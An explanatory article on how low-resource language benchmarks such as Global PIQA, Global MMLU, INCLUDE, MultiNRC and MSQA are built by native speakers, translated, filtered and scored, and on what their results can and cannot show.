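# Benchmarks for low-resource languages: how native speakers build them and what the scores can show

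## What is a low-resource language, and what does a benchmark for one contain?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting which word or fragment of a word comes next in a very large body of writing. How well it handles a language depends heavily on how much writing in that language its developers could collect, an amount that varies widely between languages. Researchers call a language low-resource if it has little digital text, annotated data (text that people have labelled by hand) or software, however many people speak it. To find out what a model can do in such a language, they use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare different models on the same test.

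A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. Yoruba has tens of millions, mostly in south-western Nigeria, but *UnifiedCrawl* (2024), a collection drawn from the public web archive Common Crawl, contains only 0.9 gigabytes of pages wholly in Yoruba, or about 2 gigabytes including pages with some text in other languages. Dutch has fewer speakers but fills 397.5 gigabytes in *FineWeb2* (2025), another collection of web text. The two collections filter pages differently, so the comparison is rough, but filtering is unlikely to explain a gap of around two hundred times. English alone accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, as Daniel Gerszon Mahler notes in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), while some languages of poorer countries are scarce online despite having hundreds of millions of speakers. Cherokee is the kind of low-resource language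 most people would expect, with about 2,000 speakers among the 300,000 people of the Cherokee Nation.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for calling a language low-resource. *LIMBA* (2024), a framework that takes Sardinian as its example, uses a typical definition: a language that lacks digital data, such as text or recordings, for building tools like speech recognition. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 research papers from 2017 to 2023 and found that even the papers that defined the term by data meant different kinds of data, most often labelled data. Other papers based the term on missing software, a shortage of native speakers or trained linguists, or governments that keep a language out of schools and the media.

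Nigatu and colleagues think data alone is too crude a criterion for calling a language low-resource. Their best example is Cherokee and Kalaallisut, which fall in the same class on a widely used six-class scale of data availability that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. Kalaallisut has about 50,000 speakers, is the official language of Greenland, and is used to teach children in school. Cherokee is endangered, and more Cherokee text would do little for it if nobody passes the language on. This is a good objection to using the label to decide what a language needs. The data-based definition still works for the narrower purpose of testing language models, because models learn from data.

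The cutoff for "low-resource" is a convention, though. *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 141 language varieties (distinct forms of a language, such as dialects or regional standards), counts only the bottom two of the six classes as low-resource. That puts Yoruba in its medium-resource group, along with Danish and Greek.

Some people reject the term "low-resource". In the talk *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Keoni Mahelona (2022) of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, called it "insulting" when a language still has living native speakers. Mahelona prefers "under-resourced". On this view, the speakers are the resource and the language lacks investment. Te Hiku Media's holdings support this. By the time of the talk, it had gathered 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio since 2014, as well as 505 hours of short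 recorded utterances. *High-Resource Methodological Bias in Low-Resource Investigations* (2022) also questions calling a language "low-resourced" when millions of people speak and write it every day. Researchers use the two terms for the same languages, and "under-resourced" is no more precise, but it places the cause outside the community.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark consists of test items, a scoring rule and documentation. Each item contains a question and one or more accepted answers. Some items are multiple choice, while others ask the model to write an answer, for which several wordings may be acceptable. The scoring rule turns the model's output into a number, most simply the percentage of items it gets right. The documentation records who wrote the items, in which variety of the language, how they checked them, and what others may do with them.

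*Global PIQA*, for example, takes its format from PIQA, an English test of everyday physical common sense in which each question has one right and one wrong answer. More than 350 contributors built it, mostly researchers who speak the languages. The native-authored, or non-parallel, part has 100 items in each of 136 varieties. People wrote these items directly in each language, so they differ from one language to the next. The translated, or parallel, part has the same 103 questions in 131 varieties. Two English speakers wrote the questions, a machine translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. These questions have four possible answers instead of two.

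Each native-authored item is a row in the data file, containing the question, two candidate answers, a label marking the correct one, and an identifier with a code for the language and its script ("yor_latn" is Yoruba in Latin letters). Where a dialect matters, the code has a suffix for the region. Levantine Arabic, for example, has separate sets for Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Syria. Most rows also have an English translation so that outsiders can see what the question is about. The organisers publish a short account of how each group of contributors worked. One of the Yoruba groups, for instance, adapted English questions, while another wrote its own about festivals, food and clothing.

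### One item, scored in two ways

One of the Yoruba items is about how to thin palm oil, a staple of cooking in the region. The two possible answers are to heat the oil or to add cold water. Heating is correct, because palm oil thickens as it cools and water does not mix with oil. The wrong answer is plausible because adding water does thin a soup or a sauce. A person can learn the right answer without schooling by spending time in a kitchen where people use palm oil, but a model has to work it out from the text it has been trained on.

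How the item is scored depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Asking it to choose an answer may not work, because it treats the instruction as more text to continue. So the testing program gives it the question and measures the probability it assigns to each answer as the continuation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given everything before it, and its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities.

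Every factor in that product is at most one, so a long answer tends to come out less probable than a short one, whether or not it is right. Chang and colleagues therefore divide by length:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer in bytes

The model gets the item right if the correct answer has the higher score. Suppose the heating answer is 60 bytes long with a log-probability of −30, and the cold-water answer is 40 bytes long with a log-probability of −24. The cold-water answer has the higher raw probability, but the heating answer scores higher per byte, at −0.50 against −0.60. A byte is a unit of storage, and Yoruba letters with marks under or over them take more bytes than plain English ones. A general correction for the language would not change which answer scores higher, because both are in Yoruba. The organisers also dropped items whose two answers differed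 a lot in length, wherever that still left them with 100 items.

A chat model, which its developers have further trained to follow instructions, can answer the questions directly. A program shows it each question with the answers marked A and B, asks which is more likely to be correct, and tells it to end its response with a set sentence naming the letter. The model may write up to 2,048 tokens (words or fragments of words) before that sentence. The program then finds the sentence and compares the letter with the answer labeled correct in the benchmark. The instructions are in English even when the question is in Yoruba, so the model needs to understand both languages. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently on a second run.

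The two methods can go wrong in different ways, so their scores are not interchangeable. Comparing probabilities rewards anything that makes a string of words likely, including common phrasing that has nothing to do with palm oil. A model prompted for a letter can reason correctly but lose the item because it never writes the required sentence. Chang and colleagues recommend prompting for most purposes, because base models often do badly unless they first see a few solved examples.

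Either way, a model that understands nothing will still get some items right. The score that pure guessing would earn on average is the chance level: 50% with two answers, 25% with four. It matters a good deal for reading results. If a model knows the answer to a fraction k of the items and guesses evenly among n answers on the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/n

In *Global PIQA*, the best score any model reached was 59% on the two-answer items in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, and 60% on the four-answer items in Isoko, from southern Nigeria. Random guessing would score about 50% on the Burushaski items and 25% on the Isoko items. If we assume that a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the best-scoring model for each language knew about 18% of the answers in Burushaski and 47% in Isoko. This estimate is crude, since a model can half-know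 an answer or do worse than guessing when a wrong answer is convincing, but it is a much better guide to what a model knows than the raw percentage.

### Annotators and native speakers

An annotator writes, translates, labels, checks or grades items, and often does several of these jobs. Annotators are usually required to be native speakers, which roughly means people who grew up speaking the language. That definition is clear enough for large languages but often unclear for small ones.

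For *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (2025), researchers needed people to judge how far the meaning of a compound noun follows from its parts. Irish has few native speakers, most of them live in scattered rural districts, and most lacked the linguistic training for the task. Three non-native speakers did it instead. Two had reached C2, the top of the European proficiency scale, and the researchers described one of them as comparable to a native speaker. The third was two levels lower, at B2.

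What people call their native language can also shift. Nigatu and colleagues cite Konkani, an Indian language whose speakers outside its main province now often declare a more dominant language as their native language. In *Global PIQA*, the person who checked the items in Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, had used it at school. The same benchmark includes Classical Sanskrit, for which "native speaker" can hardly have the same meaning as it does for Finnish.

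*Rethinking Annotation* (2022) tested whether learners of English, Korean and Indonesian could label data as well as native speakers, and urged researchers to question the custom of requiring native speakers. That may be fair for judgements about grammar or word meaning. It is less convincing for the palm-oil question, which a learner could read perfectly without ever having cooked with palm oil. People who grow up with a language usually know both its words and the local cooking. Benchmark builders want both kinds of knowledge, but for many languages the people who have them are scarce.

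Readers often can't tell what kind of annotators a benchmark relied on. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how natural language processing papers report their annotators, found that fewer than 35% of papers on socially grounded topics, where it should matter most, explicitly report whether the annotators were native speakers.

### How many languages have a benchmark

Most languages have no benchmark. In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) collected counts for four parts of the world. The shares in the last column are calculated from those counts.

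| Region | Languages | What the count covers | Number covered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,144 | Any speech recognition system | At least 150 | At least 7% |
| Africa | 2,144 | One major text benchmark, AfroBench | 64 | 3% |
| Africa | 2,144 | A regional language model | 20 | 0.9% |
| Southeast Asia | About 1,300 | SEACrowd, a shared data hub and benchmark suite | 36 | 2.8% |
| South Asia | About 800 | The benchmark IndicGenBench | 29 | 3.6% |
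| The Americas | Over 1,000 Indigenous languages | Indigenous-language benchmarks taken together | Fewer than 25 | Under 2.5% |

The three African figures (150, 64 and 20) are independent counts, not successive subsets. A language with speech recognition may be missing from the text benchmark, and the other way round. The rows also don't measure quite the same thing. The South Asian figure is for a single benchmark, so the number of languages with some benchmark may well be higher. For Africa, Marivate puts the total across all benchmarks at fewer than 80, not much more than the 64 in AfroBench alone.

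The speech figure is the most generous, since it counts every language for which a recogniser exists, whatever its quality. It is a lower bound based on *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages worldwide. The Americas are probably the worst served. Even *Global PIQA*, with its 141 varieties, has no Indigenous language from North or South America. Its entries from there are regional forms of French, Spanish and Portuguese.

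These are shares of languages. The share of people covered is larger, because languages with benchmarks, such as Yoruba, tend to have more speakers. Most languages without a benchmark have far fewer speakers who could write the questions.

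## Where do the questions come from?

Because so few speakers are available to write questions, most builders start from questions that already exist. Some translate an English test, and others collect exams that schools and professional bodies have set in the language. Writing new questions is the slowest option, but it is often the only way to test knowledge that English tests leave out and schools rarely examine, such as how to thin palm oil.

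### Translating an English test

Most multilingual tests of reasoning are translations from English, as Fabbri, Mares and colleagues (2025) note in *MultiNRC*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Translation is attractive because the questions already have answers, machine translation costs little, and every language gets the same items.

The amount of human work that goes into translating a benchmark varies a lot. For MMLU-ProX, released in 2025, several language models translated a hard English knowledge test into 28 other languages, and experts then reviewed the results. For BenchMAX, three native speakers independently corrected each machine-translated question. People translated MGSM entirely by hand, which was manageable because it has only 250 school maths problems. Alhanai and colleagues produced versions of Winogrande and parts of MMLU in eight African languages. Winogrande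 tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and MMLU is a large English knowledge test.

A translated question can be wrong, or it can be correct but written in translationese, which is unnatural wording carried over from the source language, such as English word order or an English idiom translated word for word. This matters in a benchmark because the wording may cause a model less difficulty than it causes a speaker of the language. Such wording may even be common in the training data of a model that learned the language largely from machine-translated text.

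Even a perfectly translated test may include questions about things that few speakers of the language need to know. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. Its 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to medicine, and include US history and American law. Developers have often used machine translations of it to test their models in other languages. In *Global MMLU* (2024), a project of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, Singh, Romanou and colleagues set out to improve the translations and to measure how much of the test depends on knowledge of the West.

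### How Global MMLU covers 42 languages

Singh and colleagues first translated the whole test into 41 languages with Google Translate. They avoided using a language model partly because models tend to favour text they have generated, which could have given some of the tested models an advantage. They also compared Google Translate with GPT-3.5, which had been used for an earlier translation of MMLU into 26 languages, and found Google's output closer to human translations in every subject area.

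Annotators then corrected some of the machine translations. They saw each one next to the English question and edited the translation if it missed the meaning or read badly. Paid professionals did this for Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and volunteers did it for 11 other languages. For ten more, Singh and colleagues used professional translations that OpenAI had already released. The remaining 16 languages have only machine translations. Singh and colleagues count the lowest three of Joshi and colleagues' six classes as low-resource, one more than Global PIQA does, so their list includes Yoruba.

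| Who worked on the translation | Languages | Low-resource languages among them |
|---|---|---|
| Paid professionals | 14 | Swahili, Yoruba |
| Volunteers, correcting some of the machine's output | 11 | Amharic, Sinhala, Telugu |
| Machine only | 16 | Hausa, Igbo, Kyrgyz, Malagasy, Nepali, Nyanja, Shona, Somali |

Eight of the 13 low-resource languages had no human correction. A language needed only 50 human-translated questions to qualify for the volunteer group, and volunteers edited 362 questions per language on average, under 3% of the full test. The rest are machine translations that a volunteer either accepted or never saw. A model's score on the full Amharic set therefore mostly measures how well it answers questions translated by Google Translate.

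For some languages, such as Giriama, which is spoken on the Kenyan coast, machine translation has been too poor to build a test from.

### How much of MMLU is about the West

To find out which questions depend on local knowledge, 200 professional and volunteer annotators read 2,850 of the English originals, 50 from each subject. At least three people tagged each question according to whether answering it required cultural knowledge, geographic knowledge (including regional laws and units of measurement) or knowledge of a dialect of English. A tag counted if at least half of the question's annotators applied it. Singh and colleagues labelled questions with at least one such tag "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic", then applied these labels to the same questions in the other 41 languages.

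The annotators labelled 792 questions, or 28%, as culturally sensitive. Among the questions that needed geographic knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the cultural tags, 86.5% were for Western culture and 1.1% for African culture. About three-quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

One of the sensitive questions asks how an implied warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of American commercial law. An accountant in Madagascar has little reason to know the answer, even if the question is translated flawlessly into Malagasy.

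The 28% depends on a broad definition of "cultural", though. Singh and colleagues told annotators to include philosophical concepts, such as Hume's account of practical reason, and logical fallacies, which many people would say are the same everywhere. A stricter definition would give a lower figure. The share also varies by subject, from about 3% in science, technology and mathematics to 68% in the humanities, and the sample gave every subject equal weight regardless of its size in the full test.

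Singh and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the annotators agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was high in most subjects, but annotators disagreed noticeably in six, including US history. They disagreed most in Moral Scenarios, although the majority vote labelled every sampled question there as sensitive. The concentration on America and Europe is much too strong for these disagreements to explain, but they make the exact percentage less certain.

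### Do the rankings change?

A translated test that rewards knowledge of America might also favour the wrong model for users elsewhere. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, first on all 2,850 labelled questions and then on the sensitive and agnostic questions separately. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, by a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, 5.7 models changed rank, by a combined 7.3 places. Chinese was the extreme case, with 12 of the 14 models changing rank.

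These shifts are smaller than they may sound, because 7.3 places is the total for 14 models, or about half a place each. Some of the contrast is also built into the comparison. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them could hardly differ much from the overall ranking. There are fewer sensitive questions, so any ranking based on them is noisier. The humanities and social sciences also supply 82% of the sensitive questions, against 44% of the full set. A model that moves up on them may know more about Western culture, or it may just be better at history than at physics. In low-resource languages, nearly as many models changed rank on the agnostic questions (3.3) as on the sensitive ones (3.7), but the total movement was larger on the sensitive ones (7.9 places against 5.7).

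Global MMLU Lite, a smaller version, reduces the imbalance between subjects. It has 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language, drawn from the same subjects as far as possible. The first release covered only 15 languages, all with questions that people had written, translated or corrected. On the larger set, models scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones, probably because they do better in the humanities than in science and medicine. On Lite, with the subjects more closely balanced, they scored lower on the sensitive questions, and their scores varied more between languages.

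The current release, Lite V3, covers 23 languages, according to Cohere's *Global MMLU* page, and its latest additions include Oriya and Tajik. Cohere gives its size as 6,000 questions, but that figure is probably left over from the first release, since it equals 400 questions in each of 15 languages. At that rate, 23 languages would have 9,200.

### Human against machine translation

Singh and colleagues also tested models on human and machine translations of the sensitive questions, in one language from each resource group. In French, models generally did better on the human translations. In Korean, the gap was smaller for some models, but two models with strong Korean support still did better on the human translations. In Yoruba, the pattern reversed, and the study's two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored much higher on the machine translations than on the professional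 ones.

Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If so, machine-translated tests overstate models' ability in the languages where good translators are hardest to find and builders are most tempted to use machine translation. But they did not test this explanation, and Yoruba was the only low-resource language in their comparison. Mistakes in the human translation could also produce the gap.

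### Localising the questions

Better translation does not remove the American content. Users of Global MMLU can exclude the culturally sensitive questions, but the benchmark does not replace them with questions about Yoruba or Malagasy life, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge in the published version (2025).

Localisation goes further than translation by adapting names, objects and assumptions to the target community. In the simplest cases, a translator converts miles to kilometres or gives the characters local names. Some tests make no sense without localisation. IFEval, for example, is an English test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Some of its instructions require an answer in capital letters, which the Amharic script doesn't have.

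Localisation takes more skill than correcting a translation, because the localiser has to notice what a question assumes. The European Commission's translation department and the European Master's in Translation, a network of university programmes, are localising MMLU into 11 European languages. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes how master's students translate, revise and manage the project as part of their training, and reports methodological, administrative and workflow difficulties. Students are a useful source of labour, but the approach depends on universities that train translators in the language.

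The amount of human work behind a benchmark still varies widely among European languages. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) lists the versions of IFEval available in 50 of them. Native speakers or professional translators curated ten versions, and another ten are localised and verified. The other 30, including Irish, Welsh, Faroese and Sardinian, are machine translations with localisation. Basque, Catalan and Galician are among the ten curated versions but Polish and Italian are not, so the number of speakers alone doesn't determine how much human work a language gets. The Basque version comes from a research centre for Basque language technology, and having such an institution may matter more.

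Localisation has a limit, however. Replacing American commercial law with Malagasy law changes the correct answer and often the difficulty. The localiser is then writing a new question, which loses the main advantage of translation, that everyone answers the same items.

### Collecting exams

Schools, universities and licensing boards write exam questions in local languages every year and publish many of them with official answers. Benchmark builders have to find the exam papers, turn them into text, match each question to its answer and discard questions that can't stand alone, such as those that refer to a diagram. Because teachers and examiners have already written the questions, this is probably the cheapest way to get many questions without the unnatural phrasing that translation can introduce.

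Romanou and colleagues released INCLUDE in 2024, and Singh and colleagues describe it as one of the most extensive benchmarks of this kind. It draws on about 197,000 questions from local exams in 44 languages and 15 scripts, an average of roughly 4,500 per language. The published tests use a smaller selection of these questions. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), a review of benchmarks for European languages, notes that 15 of the 44 languages are European and that INCLUDE covers more subjects than EXAMS, an earlier collection of high-school questions in 16 languages.

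Exams are good at testing the local institutional knowledge that a translated MMLU lacks. A licensing exam covers the laws of the country where the candidate will work, and a history exam covers that country's history. But examiners test the curriculum in the standard written form of the language, with questions that are easy to mark, which favours recall. Fabbri and colleagues argue that exam collections mostly test knowledge rather than reasoning and have become too easy for the best models, although their evidence is GPT-4's results on one such collection in 2023.

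Builders can also only collect exams that already exist. Nigatu and colleagues found in the literature that some governments keep a language out of schools, and a language that people use mainly at home has few exam papers. Kalaallisut, which Greenland's schools teach in, is a much better candidate for this method than Cherokee. Old papers also tend to circulate online with their answers, which creates a risk of contamination, where test items in a model's training data inflate its score.

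### Writing new questions

For *MultiNRC*, Fabbri and colleagues recruited native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese to write reasoning questions in four categories: how the language works, wordplay and riddles, customs and traditions, and maths that depends on local knowledge. One Spanish question asks for flight dates for a traveller who wants to be in Cancún for the Día de la Candelaria in 2026 and have two full weekends at the beach. To answer it, a model has to know that the holiday falls on 2 February and then work through a calendar.

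Each writer supplied a short correct answer, then saw how five leading models had responded. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of the five got it wrong. One group of native speakers checked the questions and answers, and another confirmed that the models had failed. The final set has 1,055 questions. The best of 14 models from mid-2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, answered 49% of them correctly.

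The writers had thrown out the questions that most of the five models could answer, so that 49% is not an estimate of how often o3-pro fails on French, Spanish or Chinese reasoning in general. The filter may also have distorted the ranking, because a model is likely to do worse on questions that its own mistakes helped to select. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came a few points behind o3-pro, was one of the five models used to select the questions, and o3-pro was not.

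Comparing scores in the original language with scores in English partly avoids that problem. Native speakers translated the maths and tradition questions into English. Models scored about 10 points higher on the maths questions in English than in the original language, but there was little difference on the tradition questions. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that models can often recall the local facts in the maths questions more easily in English, but lack the more specific knowledge about traditions in any language. They left the wordplay and grammar questions untranslated because puns lose their point in English, and translating English questions into French could not have produced them either.

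Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the questions in *MSQA* from documents instead. They collected sources in each language, including encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries and folklore pages. Native speakers then looked for facts tied to the culture and turned each into a question with one short answer that will not change over time, citing at least one source. Three models attempted each question five times. If a question was too easy, a person decided whether to revise it, replace it or give it a lower difficulty rating, which is a less strict filter than the one in *MultiNRC*. Inspectors then looked for one or two more sources to confirm the answer, and native speakers reviewed the result again.

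The finished benchmark, MSQA, has 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Chen and colleagues gave them to 21 models and scored each model out of 100. The score combines the share of all questions a model got right with the share it got right among those it tried to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6. The ranking differed from those on factual tests in English and Chinese. One version of Qwen 3.5 came second on both of those tests but eighth on MSQA among the models compared.

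The questions seem to be local. Chen and colleagues searched for direct English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. Translating the questions into English helped little, raising the score in one experiment from 21.1 to 25.5.

This takes a lot of labour. Reviewers generally needed a degree, non-native reviewers needed advanced language certificates, and the team met once or twice a day during the writing. The team produced about a thousand questions, half a percent of the number in INCLUDE's pool. Chen and colleagues plan to expand the set by having language models draft questions from native sources and native speakers make the final check.

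Neither benchmark covers a low-resource language. MSQA leaves out even Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. Its method would also be hard to apply to low-resource languages because it needs many reliable documents in the language, and the lack of such documents is much of what makes a language low-resource. Writers can instead draw on their own knowledge, as many of Global PIQA's contributors did. They can then ask about subjects nobody has written down, but only other speakers can check whether the answers are right.

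| Source of the questions | Main cost | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Very little | The same items in every language | Natural wording, and any reliable check on meaning |
| Translation corrected by people | Skilled bilingual readers | The same items, with fewer mistakes | Local content; some translationese may survive |
| Localisation | Translators who know both cultures | The skill each item tests, in a familiar setting | Strict equivalence between languages |
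| Existing exams | Finding and processing the papers | Natural wording, local law and history, official answers | Everyday knowledge, informal speech, and languages that schools don't use |
| New writing | Many hours from native speakers | Wordplay, customs and unwritten knowledge | Size, and identical items across languages |

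## How do native speakers write and check the questions?

When native speakers write the questions themselves, the quality of a benchmark depends heavily on the procedure they follow. *Global PIQA* is a good example because Chang and colleagues describe each step, and the procedure had to work for languages as different as Danish, Yoruba and Burushaski. The first version, released in October 2025, covered 116 language varieties and had 335 contributors from 65 countries. The organisers have since added more varieties and translated questions.

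### The call for questions

The project began as a shared task, in which an academic workshop's organisers set a problem and research groups submit their attempts. In June 2025 the Multilingual Representation Learning (MRL) Workshop, part of the language technology conference EMNLP, called for test questions in any language except English. Its call notice, *Multilingual Physical Reasoning Datasets* (2025), invited researchers who speak such a language natively or have close connections to native speakers. The organisers publicised it through social media and research communities such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, so it mostly reached people already close to the field.

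The detailed instructions in the MRL Workshop's *MRL 2025 Shared Task on Multilingual Physical Reasoning Datasets* (2025) required each group to submit at least 100 original items. Groups could add translations of the English PIQA questions if they marked them, but these did not count towards the 100. The organisers chose 100 because it was low enough not to discourage volunteers but high enough to make them think carefully about how they wrote. With so few items, any score has a wide margin of error.

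The two answers to a question had to be as similar as possible, ideally differing in only one or two words. One sample item asks what happens when a light metal cup falls off a counter, and the answers are identical except that the cup either shatters or bounces. Another has two versions of a long fudge recipe, and the wrong one adds five eggs. Because the answers are nearly identical, a model can't pick the right one by its length, detail or quality of writing. But the format also favours knowledge that can be made wrong by changing a single word. It is easier to write such a pair about how to thin palm oil than about why a family seats its guests in a certain order.

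The organisers also advised against too many short items, which larger models might find too easy, and encouraged questions that would be hard to translate into English. Each group submitted its items with a description of how it had written them, detailed enough for another speaker of the language to build a comparable set. At least one native speaker had to check each item, and the group had to report how many had done so.

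In this shared task, groups could send the organisers a few items or a draft for comments before the deadline, whereas in most shared tasks they have little contact with the organisers until then. A month before the deadline of 15 September, the organisers held question sessions at times that suited different time zones. If a dataset failed a check, they worked with its writers to fix it. They rejected it only if the writers stopped responding, would not make a required change, or ran into an organisational obstacle. The organisers offered all contributors co-authorship of the paper.

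The organisers kept accepting missing languages after the deadline, though submissions have now closed. The MRL Workshop's *MRL 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an archived page for the project, especially invited low-resource languages and "non-prestige varieties", meaning forms of a language with low social standing. Accepting late submissions probably explains much of the benchmark's coverage, but it also means that the list of languages depends on who volunteered and kept answering emails. The organisers also rebuilt the benchmark without data from contributors at institutions on a US sanctions list, because the main machine-learning venues would not review work done with those institutions.

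### How the groups wrote their items

The groups wrote and checked their items in different ways. The Uyghur writer drew on proverbs, folklore and instruction manuals, and five native speakers proofread every item. A group working in Hindi, Marathi and Tamil read its items aloud to parents, grandparents and younger relatives. The Peruvian Spanish group adapted things its members had heard friends and family say, and kept the colloquial tenses and punctuation. For Hawaiian, second-language speakers wrote the items and native speakers verified them. One Estonian group tried each item on six models and dropped or rewrote those that all six answered correctly. This makes the set harder, but partly because it selects questions that current models happen to miss, as in *MultiNRC*.

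Some items in the native-authored part are translations. One group adapted questions from English and Hindi textbooks for Indian competitive exams and translated them into 12 languages. All the items in Punjabi, Nagamese and Dhundhari come from this group. Another group wrote its questions in English, and native speakers translated them into Hungarian and Romanian. These items may have local settings, but they don't test whether a model can handle sentences originally written in the language.

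In the first version, more than one native speaker had checked 72.9% of the final items, so the other 27.1% relied on one speaker's judgement. One person can easily miss their own errors or mistake a family habit for a custom of the whole community.

### Drafts from language models

In the first version, 16 of the 132 groups used a language model to draft items, but several got few usable items this way. One Indonesian group kept only 14.6% of its drafts after removing those that were wrong, ambiguous, badly phrased or nearly identical to others. A Japanese group asked ChatGPT for 300 new questions that required knowledge of Japanese customs and kept 66 (22.0%). It also had ChatGPT adapt English PIQA questions to Japanese life and kept 35 of 145.

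Other groups gave up on drafting questions with models. In Azerbaijani, trials with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced poor questions. A Tamil group found the models' drafts generic, obvious or culturally inaccurate, and wrote or substantially rewrote all its questions. A Dutch group did use models, but found their drafts severely lacking without heavy editing, even though Dutch has far more text online than most of the languages in the benchmark. These trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may well draft better questions.

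Even a better drafting model can only write questions about things it has some knowledge of, so its questions are likely to miss the gaps in that knowledge, and perhaps in the knowledge of similar models. Native speakers can correct bad drafts, but correcting them doesn't add the missing questions.

The group working on Zarma, a language spoken in Niger and neighbouring countries, used this method for all of its questions. Models generated the questions in French, a machine translated them into Zarma, and native speakers corrected and cross-checked the results. This takes less labour than writing questions from scratch, which matters for a language with few available writers. The items were not trivial, since the best model scored only 79% on them. Across the current version as a whole, fewer than 5% of the native-authored items began as a model's draft.

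### Judging the items in English

The organisers could not read most of the submitted languages, so they relied on machine translation into English. They first translated about 20 random items from each dataset with Google Translate to look for gross errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated every item. The organisers used the translations to check whether the labels on easy questions marked the right answer, and found two datasets in which the labels were often reversed. They worked with the writers to correct them.

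One of the two lead organisers, a native English speaker, also used the translations to decide which items to keep. This organiser removed puzzles and programming questions, because they do not test common sense, and obscure historical facts where possible. Another rule was to drop items that looked both generic and extremely easy, such as one asking whether heated water becomes hot or cold. The organisers dropped about 2,000 of 31,000 items.

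Trivial and off-task questions should be removed, but it is hard to judge from an English translation how difficult a question is in the original language. The Bulgarian group wrote items that depend on word endings, and a translation may drop the endings or give away the answer. One of the Hebrew groups warned that translating some of its items could change which answer is correct. Items like these can look too easy or broken to someone reading them in English. Native speakers later reviewed the translations of the items chosen for the benchmark and changed 48.7% of them, by 27 characters on average. Many of those changes were probably small, but the organiser had judged the items by the uncorrected translations.

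The same organiser decided which items were culturally specific. An item counted if its writers had marked it so, and otherwise if it met one of three criteria:

- it describes a particular holiday, tradition, piece of folklore or saying;
- its correct answer is likely to differ between regions, as with traffic rules or social norms;
- it contains a word that does not translate well into English, such as the name of a local dish, garment or brand.

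City names did not count, and neither did foods with common English names, such as rice or beans. This was meant to keep the organiser from labelling items by stereotype. An item can still meet the criteria without testing local knowledge because, as Chang and colleagues note, a model can often work out the answer from the rest of the question even if it doesn't know the local word.

The labels can miss local content. The Sundanese writers, from western Java, said their questions covered local foods, customs, music and traditions, but only 6% of the questions were labelled culturally specific. The best model scored 70% on this set, one of the lowest results in the benchmark, which suggests the questions were not generic. The labels can also exaggerate local content, because the organisers leaned towards "culturally specific" when a translation was too poor to make the topic clear. This is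 most likely in languages that machines translate badly.

Labels for the Indian exam questions can vary widely. In Punjabi, Nagamese and Dhundhari, 17% of the items are labelled culturally specific. Another group translated questions from the same source into Braj, a language of northern India, where the figure is 82%. The questions are largely the same, so most of the difference must come from the labelling. The share of items labelled culturally specific is therefore only a rough guide to the content of the questions.

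### Cutting each language to 100

After these removals the organisers had about 29,000 items (27,000 in the first version), spread very unevenly across languages. Hindi and Yoruba had about 1,400 each, while many languages had barely 100. To make the benchmark cheap to run and give every language equal weight, they cut each language to exactly 100 items.

They filtered the items in four stages. First they removed about 60 items with repeated questions. Then they removed about 1,600 whose two answers differed in length by more than about 25 English characters, after adjusting for how much storage each language needs for the same content. Next they removed about 1,200 that shared more than half of their less common words with another item, which keeps a language from having many questions about the same dish. Finally, they selected from the remaining items, giving priority first to culturally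 specific ones and then to ones that had not started as a model's draft. This last stage discarded far more items than the other three together.

The organisers skipped any filtering stage that would have left a language with fewer than 100 questions. The Yoruba set therefore contains the 100 most local and varied of about 1,400 questions written by four groups, while the Ekpeye set contains all 100 questions written by one speaker from southern Nigeria. The languages with the fewest writers got the least filtering, although a second opinion would have been most useful for them.

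Finally, the organisers sent the chosen items back to the contributors for a second review, which native speakers completed for 126 of the 136 varieties. They changed the original wording or label of 7.3% of the items. In Malayalam, they replaced 22 nonsensical questions out of 100. Those questions had already passed the first round of checks and the organisers' reading of the English, which is strong evidence that one round is not enough. The organisers published the benchmark with the larger pool of items alongside it, under terms that forbid using it to train models.

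### Correcting the translated questions

The translated part of the benchmark started from 109 English questions, some of them based on native-authored items that leading models had got wrong. Gemini translated each question and each answer separately, because when it translated them together it sometimes "corrected" the wrong answers, which would have ruined the item. Separate translation caused smaller problems, such as mismatched grammatical gender or a number written as digits in the question and as words in the answer. Native speakers fixed most of these.

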